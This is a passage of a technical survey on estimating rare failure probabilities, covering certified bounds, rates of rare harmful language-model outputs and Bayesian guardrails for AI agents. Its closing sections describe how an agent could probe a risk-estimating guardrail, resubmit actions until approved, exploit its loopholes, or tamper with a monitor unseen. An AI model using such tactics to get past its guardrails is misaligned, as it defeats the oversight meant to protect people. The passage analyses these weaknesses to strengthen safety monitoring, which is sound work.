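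Finding no missed failure region is weaker evidence than finding one, because an optimiser, like a surrogate, can miss a narrow dip in g. Arief and colleagues describe automated searches for dangerous scenarios, such as adaptive stress testing, as easier to apply than formal verification but less rigorous.

Engineers often know about failure modes that are not apparent from g, such as a jammed valve or two alarms that share a power supply. The analyst can start a run at each known mode, or estimate its probability separately, and check whether the original samples included it. If they did not, the sampler is incomplete. However, a list of modes based on past accidents may leave out the failures of a new kind of system. Arief and colleagues make this objection to vehicle test programmes such as Euro NCAP, whose prepared cases come from databases of crashes involving human drivers.

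### Enclosing the failure set

A certified bound counts every input as a possible failure until it is proved safe. The inputs not yet proved safe form an *outer approximation* of the failure set, which contains every failure region, including any that have not been found. Their total probability is therefore an upper bound on p.

Proving more than one point safe at a time requires an assumption about the system. Arief and colleagues assume *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that making any input more extreme never turns a failure into a safe outcome. Every safe run then proves that all less extreme inputs are safe too. The two-region example has this property, since raising u₁ or u₂ can never prevent a failure. A single safe run at (3.9, 4.9) proves that the system is safe whenever u₁ ≤ 3.9 and u₂ ≤ 4.9, so

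p ≤ Φ(−3.9) + Φ(−4.9) = 4.86 × 10⁻⁵,

which is only 1.5 times the true value. To certify the wrong estimate of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, the analyst would need safe runs with u₁ at about 5 or above, and every such run fails.

Their method, Deep-PrAE, turns this into an algorithm:

1. Draw a first set of inputs with any method, run the simulator on each, and label it safe or failed.
2. Train a ReLU network to separate the two labels. Then shift its threshold until every input it calls safe is less extreme than some safe run.
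3. Count all other inputs as failures, find every dominating point of this outer set with a mixed-integer solver, and estimate the set's probability by importance sampling.

The last step does not run the simulator, because the network defines the set. The importance sampling is also reliable, because the network describes the set exactly and the solver can find all of its dominating points. The result is an upper bound on p, apart from sampling error. The same reasoning applied to the failed runs gives a lower bound.

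The analyst could skip the network and use the region below the safe runs directly, but its boundary is jagged and has too many dominating points. In the driving example it had 5,644, compared with 42 for the network. In the two-input example, the direct version's upper bound was up to a hundred times looser. Deep-PrAE's bounds contained the true value in every two-input case, even though its first step used the cross-entropy samples that had found only one of the two dominating points.

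The guarantee assumes monotonicity, which rules out isolated failure regions. If two inputs both cause failure, so does the input that takes the more extreme value of each coordinate, and this connects them. For a system that fails when a stiffness falls within a band, the method could certify a bound that is too low. Arief and colleagues describe the driving example as only close to monotone, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. They also restrict the failure set to inputs whose coordinates are all positive, though they say the approach extends to the whole space.

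They report that about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds are enough to check whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ with a relative error of about 1%, compared with 3.7 months for crude Monte Carlo. That 1% is the bound's sampling error, not its distance above p. Their theorem on this distance includes a term that, ignoring logarithms, shrinks only as the d-th root of the number of first-stage runs, where d is the number of inputs. With 15 inputs, halving that term takes about 33,000 times as many first-stage runs.

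### How loose monotone bounds become

Engineers used monotonicity before anyone combined it with neural networks. *Accelerated Monte Carlo Estimation of Exceedance Probabilities under Monotonicity Constraints* (Bousquet, 2010) formalised a bounding method that de Rocquigny had proposed in 2009. A later review, *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024), measured the gap between the upper and lower bounds after 200 steps on a test function with a known p. The table gives this gap divided by p.

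| Inputs | p = 5 × 10⁻² | p = 5 × 10⁻³ | p = 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.66 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 2.38 | 5.40 | 8.59 |

With four inputs and the smallest p, the upper bound could be nearly ten times the true value. If each step takes one run, a crude audit of the same size would give a bound 30 times the true value that holds only with 95% confidence. Monotonicity therefore helps, but Bousquet wants an upper bound within a factor of ten of p and calls these results a bit frustrating for industrial use.

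The same property helps when the analyst has test results for separate components and knows how they are connected. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) treats systems in which repairing a component never makes the system worse. If each component's reliability lies in a known range, the system's reliability lies between its value with all components at their worst and its value with all at their best. The method uses these bounds to compute confidence limits for the system from component test counts.

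### Bounds from smoothness

A known limit L on how fast g can change also gives bounds on p, because each safe run shows that nearby points are safe too. Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function*, divide the input space into cubes and run the simulator at the centre of each. Unless the value there and L prove that the whole cube is safe or that all of it fails, the algorithm splits the cube and repeats the test. The total probability of the failed cubes is a lower bound on p, and adding the probability of the undecided cubes gives an upper bound.

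In their one-input example, p is 2.08 × 10⁻³. Eight runs place it between 1.3 × 10⁻³ and 3.5 × 10⁻³. (They print the upper bound as 2.5 × 10⁻³, but their input distribution and their stated gap of 2.2 × 10⁻³ both give 3.5 × 10⁻³.)

With d ≥ 2 inputs, the guaranteed gap after n runs shrinks as n^(−1/(d−1)). Halving it takes 32 times as many runs with six inputs and about 500,000 times as many with 20. Bernard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate under the same general assumptions, so improving on it requires stronger assumptions about g. *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (2012) derives a bound for cases where no further runs are possible. It is the sharpest upper bound that follows from L, the existing observations and a lower limit on the average of g.

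In another proposal that Bousquet reviews, the analyst shifts a surrogate towards failure until it is no higher than g at any of n independent test runs. With confidence 1 − α, the shifted surrogate then exceeds g with probability at most (C/n) log(n/α), where C is a constant below 6. The analyst must add this bound to the failure probability computed from the surrogate. With 100,000 test runs and 95% confidence, it could be as large as 8.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is 29 times the bound from a failure-free crude audit of the same size. The number of real runs needed therefore still grows as 1/p, even with the surrogate.

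### Checking a small network exhaustively

For a neural network, the analyst can calculate guaranteed output limits from the weights instead of assuming a value of L. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) start with a box that contains the whole input space and pass its limits through the network one layer at a time. If the output limits show that every input in the box is safe, they add the box's probability to a total for safe boxes. If the limits show that every input fails, they add it to a total for failed boxes. Otherwise they split the box and check each part. At any time, p is at least the total for failed boxes and at most 1 minus the total for safe boxes.

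This procedure cannot miss an isolated failure region, because any box that contains part of the region remains undecided or is classed as failed. But to prove that p is below 10⁻⁶, the procedure must find safe boxes that together hold more than 99.9999% of the input probability. The general problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so the procedure can take too long to be practical for a large network with many inputs.

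The algorithm is feasible for small networks. On ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier exhaustive method. Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors in the probability calculations, though they say the method could be extended to do so. Their bound applies to the network under an assumed input distribution, so the failure probability may be higher if the aircraft's sensors produce differently distributed inputs in service.

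### What a report should state

A report on a small failure probability should give:

- the input distribution, the definition of failure and the limit that the decision requires;
- the estimate of p_found with its error bar, and where the failures lie;
- the number of independent crude runs, the number of failures among them and the resulting upper bound on p;
- every method and starting point tried, including runs that the analyst discarded as outliers;
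- the results of deliberate searches and of tests for each known failure mode;
- any certified upper bound, the assumption behind it and the evidence for that assumption;
- the largest p_missed that the checks leave possible, or a plain statement that they set no useful limit.

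## Measuring rare failures of AI systems

The first items on that list are harder to supply for an AI system than for a bridge, because nobody knows exactly which inputs users will send, and deciding whether an answer is harmful often takes another model. Researchers have still applied most of the methods described so far to trained models, mainly where they could check the results by brute force.

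### Image classifiers, agents and cars

In 2018, Stefan Webb and colleagues used adaptive multilevel splitting to estimate how often random changes to an image make a classifier fail. Each level was a value of a score for how close the classifier was to an error, so the method could miss any failure region where the score did not rise as inputs approached it. Parulekar and Liu (2026) have since adapted the method to language models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

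In 2018, Jonathan Uesato and co-authors studied agents that learn by trial and error. They trained a second model to predict when an agent would fail and used its predictions to choose test cases. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to supply enough examples of failure, so they took examples from weaker agents. This works if the finished agent still fails in the same kinds of situation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues rely on a similar assumption in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), where they deliberately make a language model less safe to study its rare harmful answers.

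For self-driving software, Matthew O'Kelly and co-authors applied the cross-entropy method to simulated highway traffic in 2018. The method can cover only the failures that its family of proposal distributions can represent. In 2020, Aman Sinha and co-authors moved samples through a series of distributions, from ordinary conditions to dangerous ones. They used *bridge sampling*, which estimates the ratio of two distributions' normalising constants from samples of both. It requires the two distributions to overlap. Later work on vehicles includes Arief and colleagues' certified bounds and Kruse and colleagues' F-16 tests.

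### Tilting a generative model towards failure

In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) use exponential tilting to search for failures of vehicles and other software-controlled machines. They train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, on pairs of inputs and resulting trajectories. They also fit a surrogate score S to simulator runs to estimate how close each pair z is to failure. The method then samples from the diffusion model's density multiplied by exp(βS(z)), where β sets the strength of the tilt.

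Let p be the failure probability under the diffusion model, and let M_fail and M_safe be the averages of exp(βS) over its failures and its safe outcomes. Tilting changes the failure probability to

p M_fail / (p M_fail + (1 − p) M_safe),

which exceeds p exactly when M_fail is greater than M_safe. Their main theorem gives a ranking condition under which tilting never lowers the failure rate: for every threshold, a failure must be at least as likely as a safe outcome to score above it. With a score that ranks failures below safe outcomes, tilting makes failures rarer. (A corollary claims that strong tilting eventually samples only failures. As printed, it compares the lowest score among failures with the lowest among safe outcomes, but the proof needs the highest among safe outcomes.)

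The ranking condition applies to failures as a whole, so a score can meet it without distinguishing most failures from safe outcomes. Suppose p is 10⁻⁴, and 1% of this probability lies in region A, where S is 10. The other 99% lies in region B, where S is 0, as it is for every safe outcome. With β = 1, the failure rate rises to 2.2%, but more than 99% of the sampled failures come from region A. A batch of 1,000 samples would contain about 22 failures, and there is about a 90% chance that none would come from region B. In that case, the importance-sampling estimate would be near 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of p.

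This matters less to Khandait and colleagues, whose aim is to find failures. They run each selected input through the real simulator, so every failure they report is genuine. But the samples come from a diffusion model that may not match the real system, so the frequency of failures among them may not reflect the real frequency. The researchers warn that a stronger tilt can magnify any mismatch.

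### Rare outputs from random prompts

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Both the prompt and the answer can be random. If P(x) is the probability of receiving prompt x, and h(x) is the probability that the model answers it harmfully, the failure probability for one query is

p = Σ P(x) h(x), summed over all prompts.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, simplify this by making the model deterministic, so that h(x) is either 0 or 1. They call the task *low probability estimation*. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers. After reading a prompt, each model gives every token in its 48,262-token vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and outputs the token with the highest logit. The rare event was that the model output a chosen target token.

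"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests estimation methods on prompts from eight artificial distributions, such as random Python tokens ending in a colon, with each token drawn independently. For each model and distribution, it uses up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as measured on 4.3 billion random prompts. Each method had a budget of roughly 65,000 model calls, with which random sampling would produce a given target token less than once on average.

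Two of the methods use importance sampling, and both tilt the prompt distribution towards prompts that give the target a higher logit. The first tilts the distribution at each token position separately. The second tilts the distribution over whole prompts, with density proportional to P(x) exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit and T controls the strength of the tilt. It samples from this density with a Markov chain, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

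The other approach is to extrapolate from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. Wu and Hilton record the final activations for 65,536 ordinary prompts and rescale them so that all directions are uncorrelated with variance 1. They then find the shortest vector that produces the target token, which is the counterpart of a design point. They split each activation into a part along this vector and a remainder, then combine every part along the vector with every remainder to get about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. Their estimate is the share of these that produce the target. The method's main assumption is that the two parts are independent.

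The table converts Wu and Hilton's average squared errors in log space into typical factors of error.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal curve fitted to the logit gap | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, whole prompt | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

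Importance sampling did better than extrapolation at every model size. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. They needed some adjustment because many estimates were zero, and the error is undefined for an estimate of zero. An analyst working on a new problem couldn't fit this formula because the true probabilities would be unknown.

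Parulekar and Liu ran the same benchmark without this adjustment. The importance samplers frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens because none of the sampled prompts produced the target. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations and applies adaptive splitting to it, using the gap between the target's logit and the next highest logit as the level function. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat all the earlier methods on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model.

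When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombined activations did better because their errors were mostly overestimates, so the ranking of the methods depended on the penalty. Parulekar and Liu trace some of their method's worst underestimates to the tails of the fitted distribution. They also note that for a token with probability 10⁻⁹, even the reference value is uncertain by about 48%, since 4.3 billion prompts produce such a token only about four times.

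Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it can work even when no search can find an input that causes the failure. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, finding a prompt that gives one particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and estimate h(x). They asked five models 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without using jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safety training. A separate model judged the answers. The table gives the share of questions that received at least one harmful answer.

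| Model | Single most likely answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To estimate h(x) with fewer answers, they build a proposal by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations so that it refuses less often. They use the cross-entropy objective to choose the steering strength, the number of tokens after which the proposal switches back to the original model, and how much of the original model's probabilities to mix in at every token.

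This mixing limits the weights less tightly than a half-and-half defensive mixture, which caps every weight at 2. When each token's probability is half original and half steered, each token can multiply the weight by up to 2, so the cap for a 100-token answer is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Switching back to the original model after 20 tokens lowers the cap to 2²⁰, or about a million.

With 1,000 steered answers per question, the estimates mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. The comparison is convincing for h around 10⁻³ and above, where the counts are reasonably reliable. It excludes questions with a count of zero, so a question with h = 10⁻⁵ is included only about 10% of the time, and its reference value is then at least ten times too high. The comparison doesn't test estimates as small as 5.0 × 10⁻¹²,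 the figure for one question with Phi-4. Such an estimate can be far too low if the steered model rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original model gives. The judge's errors also limit what anyone can measure. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model appears to fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) test much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the language model with altered parameters. They train the copy to make the event more likely, but penalise differences from the original model at each token because small differences multiply. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% at each of 100 tokens, the importance weight can change by a factor of about 14,000.

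One study tested its method on over 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one group of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as crude Monte Carlo, with training included. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates, each using 128 draws, fell on average within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

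Yang and colleagues also tried a Markov chain method that makes local changes to an answer. It found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵, which they attribute to the difficulty of reaching isolated groups of answers by small steps. To keep their own training from concentrating on the answers that are easiest to find, they adjust the penalty according to the effective sample size. But the effective sample size cannot reveal a region that no draw has reached, as the draws around (0, 5) showed. The evidence for their method is therefore its agreement with the independent probabilities, which will not exist for a large model's rarest failures.

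When splitting is applied to an answer as the model writes it, the ideal level function is again the committor, here the probability that the text so far will end in the event. Even for the smaller model, ten tokens can form about 10⁴⁷ sequences, so computing the committor exactly is impossible. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead guide the splitting with the model's internal activations. They sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards the partial answers that look most likely to reach the event. They report better efficiency and reliability than direct sampling. Like other splitting methods, theirs could drop an answer that looks harmless until late in the text.

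### Forecasting from a test set to deployment

A developer may test a thousand prompts before release and then receive millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst of the later prompts from the worst of the tested ones. They convert each test prompt's h into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln h), which rises with h. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls off as exp(b − aψ) when ψ is large. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The value of h that one prompt in n exceeds, Q(n), then satisfies

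−ln Q(n) = exp(−b/a) n^(−1/a).

Each tenfold increase in n therefore divides −ln Q by the same factor. For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has h above 10⁻⁹ and one in 1,000 has h above 10⁻⁶. −ln Q then falls by a third, from 20.7 to 13.8. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, one prompt in 10,000 has h above 10⁻⁴ and one in 100,000 has h above about 0.002.

The main experiment used 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written prompts for each. To save compute, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest h among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores,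 was too low 72% of the time. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers counted answers that contained a key term for the substance. Those forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest h would exceed one half 75% of the time.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast using 25 rewrites of each of 309 questions. They put a random 30% of the rewrites in the test set and treated the rest as deployment. Nearly every question would then have had rewrites in both sets, so the good result is evidence that the forecast works for new wordings of familiar questions, but little evidence that it works for new kinds of question.

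### When a cluster of prompts is missing

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Even if this is true, a small test set can miss a separate cluster of dangerous prompts. Neither they nor Wu and Hilton tested this case, but its consequences follow from how their methods work.

Suppose that, in the example above, one prompt in 50,000 also contains an unusual string that makes the model answer harmfully half the time. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no such prompt. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary prompts and can fit the formula well, and the formula forecasts an h of about 0.002 for the worst of 100,000 prompts. But those 100,000 prompts have an 86% chance of including at least one with the string, for which h is 0.5. A test set would need about 150,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including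 one with the string.

Wu and Hilton's importance samplers can find the cluster even if it is absent from an ordinary sample, because they search for prompts that raise the target token's logit. But a string that works only when complete may not raise the logit until then, so the search may miss it. The estimate is then zero unless other prompts also cause the behaviour, in which case it covers only those prompts and can look precise despite omitting the cluster.

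Extrapolation from activations can miss the cluster for a different reason. If one prompt in a million belongs to the cluster, a sample of 65,536 ordinary prompts has a 94% chance of including none. The method can still account for the cluster if its activations are more extreme versions of ordinary ones. If the string instead moves the activations in a direction that ordinary prompts hardly use, recombining the sampled activations won't reproduce that shift. The activations that produce a single target token form one connected region, so extrapolation does not have to find several regions, but it still has to estimate how often prompts lead into that region, and a sample without the cluster does not provide that information.

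### Which prompts will arrive?

*Red-teaming*, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model misbehave, finds failures but doesn't measure how common they are. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the analyst can compute each prompt's probability under both the search and the true distribution. They could compute these probabilities because their prompts consisted of independent tokens, but nobody has a formula for the probability of a prompt that a real user writes.

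Rewording a question can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4 answers harmfully with probability 9.3 × 10⁻⁷, but their estimate for a rewrite with the same meaning is 0.19. If one user in 1,000 chose the second wording and the rest chose the first, the average probability would be 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, about 200 times the estimate for the first wording alone. If one in 100,000 did, the average would be only about three times that estimate. Better sampling of the answers cannot determine which average is right, because that depends on how often users choose each wording.

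Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or small trial releases, but acknowledge that users may find new applications and attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every prompt that could arrive. If no prompt is more than K times as likely in deployment as in the test distribution, the failure probability in deployment is at most K times the failure probability in testing. For example, if the failure probability in testing is 10⁻⁹ and K = 10⁶, the failure probability in deployment is at most 10⁻³. An attacker who sends the same harmful prompt every time can make K so large that this bound is too weak to be useful.

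## Harm probabilities in AI guardrails

A developer who cannot predict which prompts will arrive can instead estimate the risk of each action when an AI system proposes it. A *guardrail* makes this estimate and blocks the action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. *Introducing LawZero*, by the Montréal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a guardrail that rejects an AI agent's proposed action if the action is likely to cause harm. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build AI systems of this kind.

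*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics of a guardrail that checks each action against many theories of how the world works. The guardrail blocks an action if the probability of harm is too high under a plausible but cautious theory. The calculation can leave out a theory, just as a simulation can miss a failure region, and the estimated risk may then be far too low.

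### Averages and worst cases

A theory τ gives a probability to every possible set of observations, and gives each action x a probability of harm, h(τ). Before seeing any data, the guardrail assigns each theory a *prior weight* P(τ). After seeing data D, it assigns a *posterior weight* P(τ | D), which is proportional to P(τ) times the probability of the data under τ. The natural estimate of the risk is the posterior average,

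P(harm | x, D) = Σ P(τ | D) h(τ), summed over all theories.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare the theories to a committee whose members' views all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their views is like taking a vote, which goes wrong if the correct member is in the minority. If the committee instead adopts the highest harm probability that any member gives, its estimate cannot be lower than the correct member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail also needs a rule for deciding which ones to ignore.

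### Two bounds on the true risk

Proposition 3.3 applies when the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the true theory, τ*, belongs to a countable set of distinct theories and has a prior weight above zero. For each action, the guardrail finds the theory τ̃ with the largest product P(τ | D) h(τ). This theory is the counterpart of a design point, since it is the most probable way for harm to occur. The proposition guarantees that, after some number N of observations, the true probability of harm is at most h(τ̃).

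The proof is short. With enough data, τ* has a larger posterior weight than any other theory, so

P(τ* | D) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) h(τ*),

and dividing by P(τ* | D) gives the result.

The bound can fail before N, and nobody knows N in practice. Suppose one theory has a posterior weight of 80% and a harm probability of 3%, while ten others each have a weight of 2% and a harm probability of 90%. Multiplying weight by harm probability gives 0.024 for the leading theory and 0.018 for each of the others. The rule picks the leading theory because its product is the largest, and so gives a risk of 3%, although the posterior average is about 20%.

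Proposition 4.5 drops the independence assumption, which rarely holds when an agent's earlier actions affect what it observes. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least as high as the true risk for every action at every time.

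This works because the posterior weight of the true theory is unlikely to fall far. Suppose that an action causes harm once in 1,000 trials, that under a rival theory it never does, and that both theories start with a weight of one half. The chance that 3,000 trials pass without harm is 5%, and the true theory's weight would then fall to 4.7%. In general, the chance that its weight ever drops below δ times its starting value is at most δ.

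The guarantee requires a small α when the true theory has a low prior weight. If that weight is 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes favouring simpler theories, for example those with shorter descriptions. If every extra bit of description halves the prior weight, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. α must then be even smaller, and the guardrail may keep so many theories that almost any action looks dangerous under at least one of them.

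If the true theory has no prior weight, more data may not help. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a guardrail that considers only two theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and the other that it is equally biased towards tails. As the tosses accumulate, the posterior keeps swinging from near-certainty in one wrong theory to near-certainty in the other.

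### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested their guardrails on an agent that chooses at each step among the ten arms of a bandit, a simulated slot machine. Each arm has a list of ten digits, each zero or one, and a hidden list of the same form determines the rewards. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions where both lists have a one, and the actual reward varies around this mean with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a limit E, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. Otherwise the episode lasts 25 steps, or ends earlier if the guardrail blocks every arm. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

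Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all start with equal weight. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and varied C, the harm probability above which a guardrail blocks an action.

| Guardrail | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| True harm probability ("cheating") | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior average | No deaths at small C; at larger C, frequent deaths and generally less reward than with the cheating guardrail |
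| Proposition 3.3 | Few deaths, little reward |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Few deaths, little reward |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Frequent deaths; more reward, until early deaths cut it short |

Even perfect knowledge of the risk does not prevent deaths at C = 0.1, because small risks add up over repeated actions. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the agent has a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps. Keeping the chance of death over those 25 steps below 1% would require a limit of about 0.0004 per action.

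A small α also makes the guardrail very restrictive in this set-up. A 95% guarantee from Proposition 4.5 requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and with such an α the guardrail keeps all 1,024 theories at the first step. The researchers set E to the expected highest mean reward among the arms, about 4.1. For an arm with five ones, the average chance of explosion over all theories is 14%, but the highest chance under any single theory is 81%. At C = 0.1, the guardrail would accept only arms with two ones or fewer. About 57% of episodes have no such arm and end before the agent acts.

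The proposition gives no guarantee when α is above 1/1,024. In a separate test with randomly chosen arms, the estimate still exceeded the true risk much more often than the proposition requires. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. Most of the overestimates were for less dangerous actions, so the overall results looked good despite failures on the actions that mattered most.

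### A theory the sampler never visits

The bandit's guardrails could evaluate all 1,024 theories. A guardrail for a general AI system would have far too many to list, so it would have to sample them. The sampler could miss a theory, just as an estimator of rare failures can miss a failure region.

Suppose one theory has a posterior weight of 0.02 and gives a proposed action a harm probability of 0.9, while all the others give it no chance of harm. The posterior average is 0.018, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 should block the action. If it estimates the risk from 100 independent draws from the posterior, the possible results are:

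| Draws of the dangerous theory | Chance | Average over draws | Maximum over draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0, allows | 0, allows |
| 1 | 27% | 0.009, allows | 0.9, blocks |
| 2 or more | 60% | At least 0.018, blocks | 0.9, blocks |

The average wrongly allows the action 40% of the time and the maximum 13% of the time. The maximum is safer when the dangerous theory appears in the sample, but gives no protection when it doesn't. All 100 draws then give a risk of zero, so the error bar has no width, as with other samples that miss a failure region. It takes 149 independent draws to have a 95% chance of including the theory.

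More draws may not help if they come from a Markov chain, because the chain can get trapped around one theory just as it can get trapped in one failure region. For example, a falling pressure reading could mean that a pipe is leaking or that a sensor has failed. A chain that starts at the failed-sensor theory and cannot cross to the leak theory will never sample it.

Omitting theories can only lower the maximum, but it can make the average too high or too low, since the sampler may also miss theories under which the action is safe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the set of theories in Proposition 4.5 is much harder than approximating the posterior. Leaving out a single theory with a weight of 0.0005 changes the posterior average by at most 0.0005, but it can lower the maximum from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

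They also describe a case in which keeping a rival theory would be valuable. In one theory, the data record whether harm occurred, and in the other, they record only whether a monitoring system registered it. While the monitor works, both theories predict the same observations, so no amount of data can show which is right. A guardrail with a small enough α probably keeps both and can block an attempt to tamper with the monitor, provided that tampering counts as harm under the first theory. If the sampler has visited only the second theory, disabling the monitor looks safe.

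### Why underestimates cost more

Suppose an action brings a benefit of 1 if the guardrail allows it, and harm causes a loss of 100. The guardrail should then block actions with a harm probability above 1%. If it blocks a safe action because it overestimated the risk, the benefit of 1 is lost. If it allows an action with a 90% harm probability because it underestimated the risk, the expected net loss is 89. An estimator whose errors are equally large in both directions can therefore do much more damage by underestimating.

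Selection makes this worse, because only the actions that the guardrail allows have any effect. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, each with a 5% risk of harm, and the estimator misses the risk for 2% of them. The guardrail blocks 980 actions and allows the 20 whose risk was missed. It is correct for 98% of the actions and reduces the expected number of harmful outcomes from 50 to one. But every allowed action has at least five times the permitted risk, and the estimates for those actions don't show this.

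### Agents that search for approval

An agent that looks for actions the guardrail will allow can raise the share that the guardrail misjudges. If the agent can try 100 variations of a risky action, and the guardrail has an independent 2% chance of misjudging each one, the chance that at least one passes is 87%. An agent that learns which kinds of variation pass needs fewer attempts. If the guardrail has missed a theory, it may allow every action whose danger depends on that theory.

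The agent may be able to get approval by resubmitting the same action. With 100 fresh draws for each submission, the guardrail that takes the maximum over its draws misses the dangerous theory 13% of the time, so an agent that submits the same action 20 times has a 94% chance of approval. If the draws are independent, combining them across submissions would prevent this, because 2,000 draws would almost certainly include the theory, but it would not help with a trapped chain.

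Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk also tends to favor actions whose risk was underestimated, even if the estimator has no overall tendency to underestimate. Suppose 100 actions each have a true risk of 1%, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of about three in either direction (a standard deviation of 0.5 in the base-10 logarithm). The lowest of the 100 estimates is then typically about 18 times too low.

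Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio told the Guardian that the guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. That would make loopholes harder to find, but the agent would still need to find only one action that the guardrail misjudges.

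### Proposed remedies

*Amortised inference* trains a neural network in advance to approximate the posterior, so that the guardrail can answer quickly at run time. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues cite recent work on causal structures and language models as evidence that this is feasible. The guardrail can then draw more samples, but this does not help if the network has never learned to propose a particular theory. The network's errors also stay the same until someone retrains it, which gives an agent time to find them.

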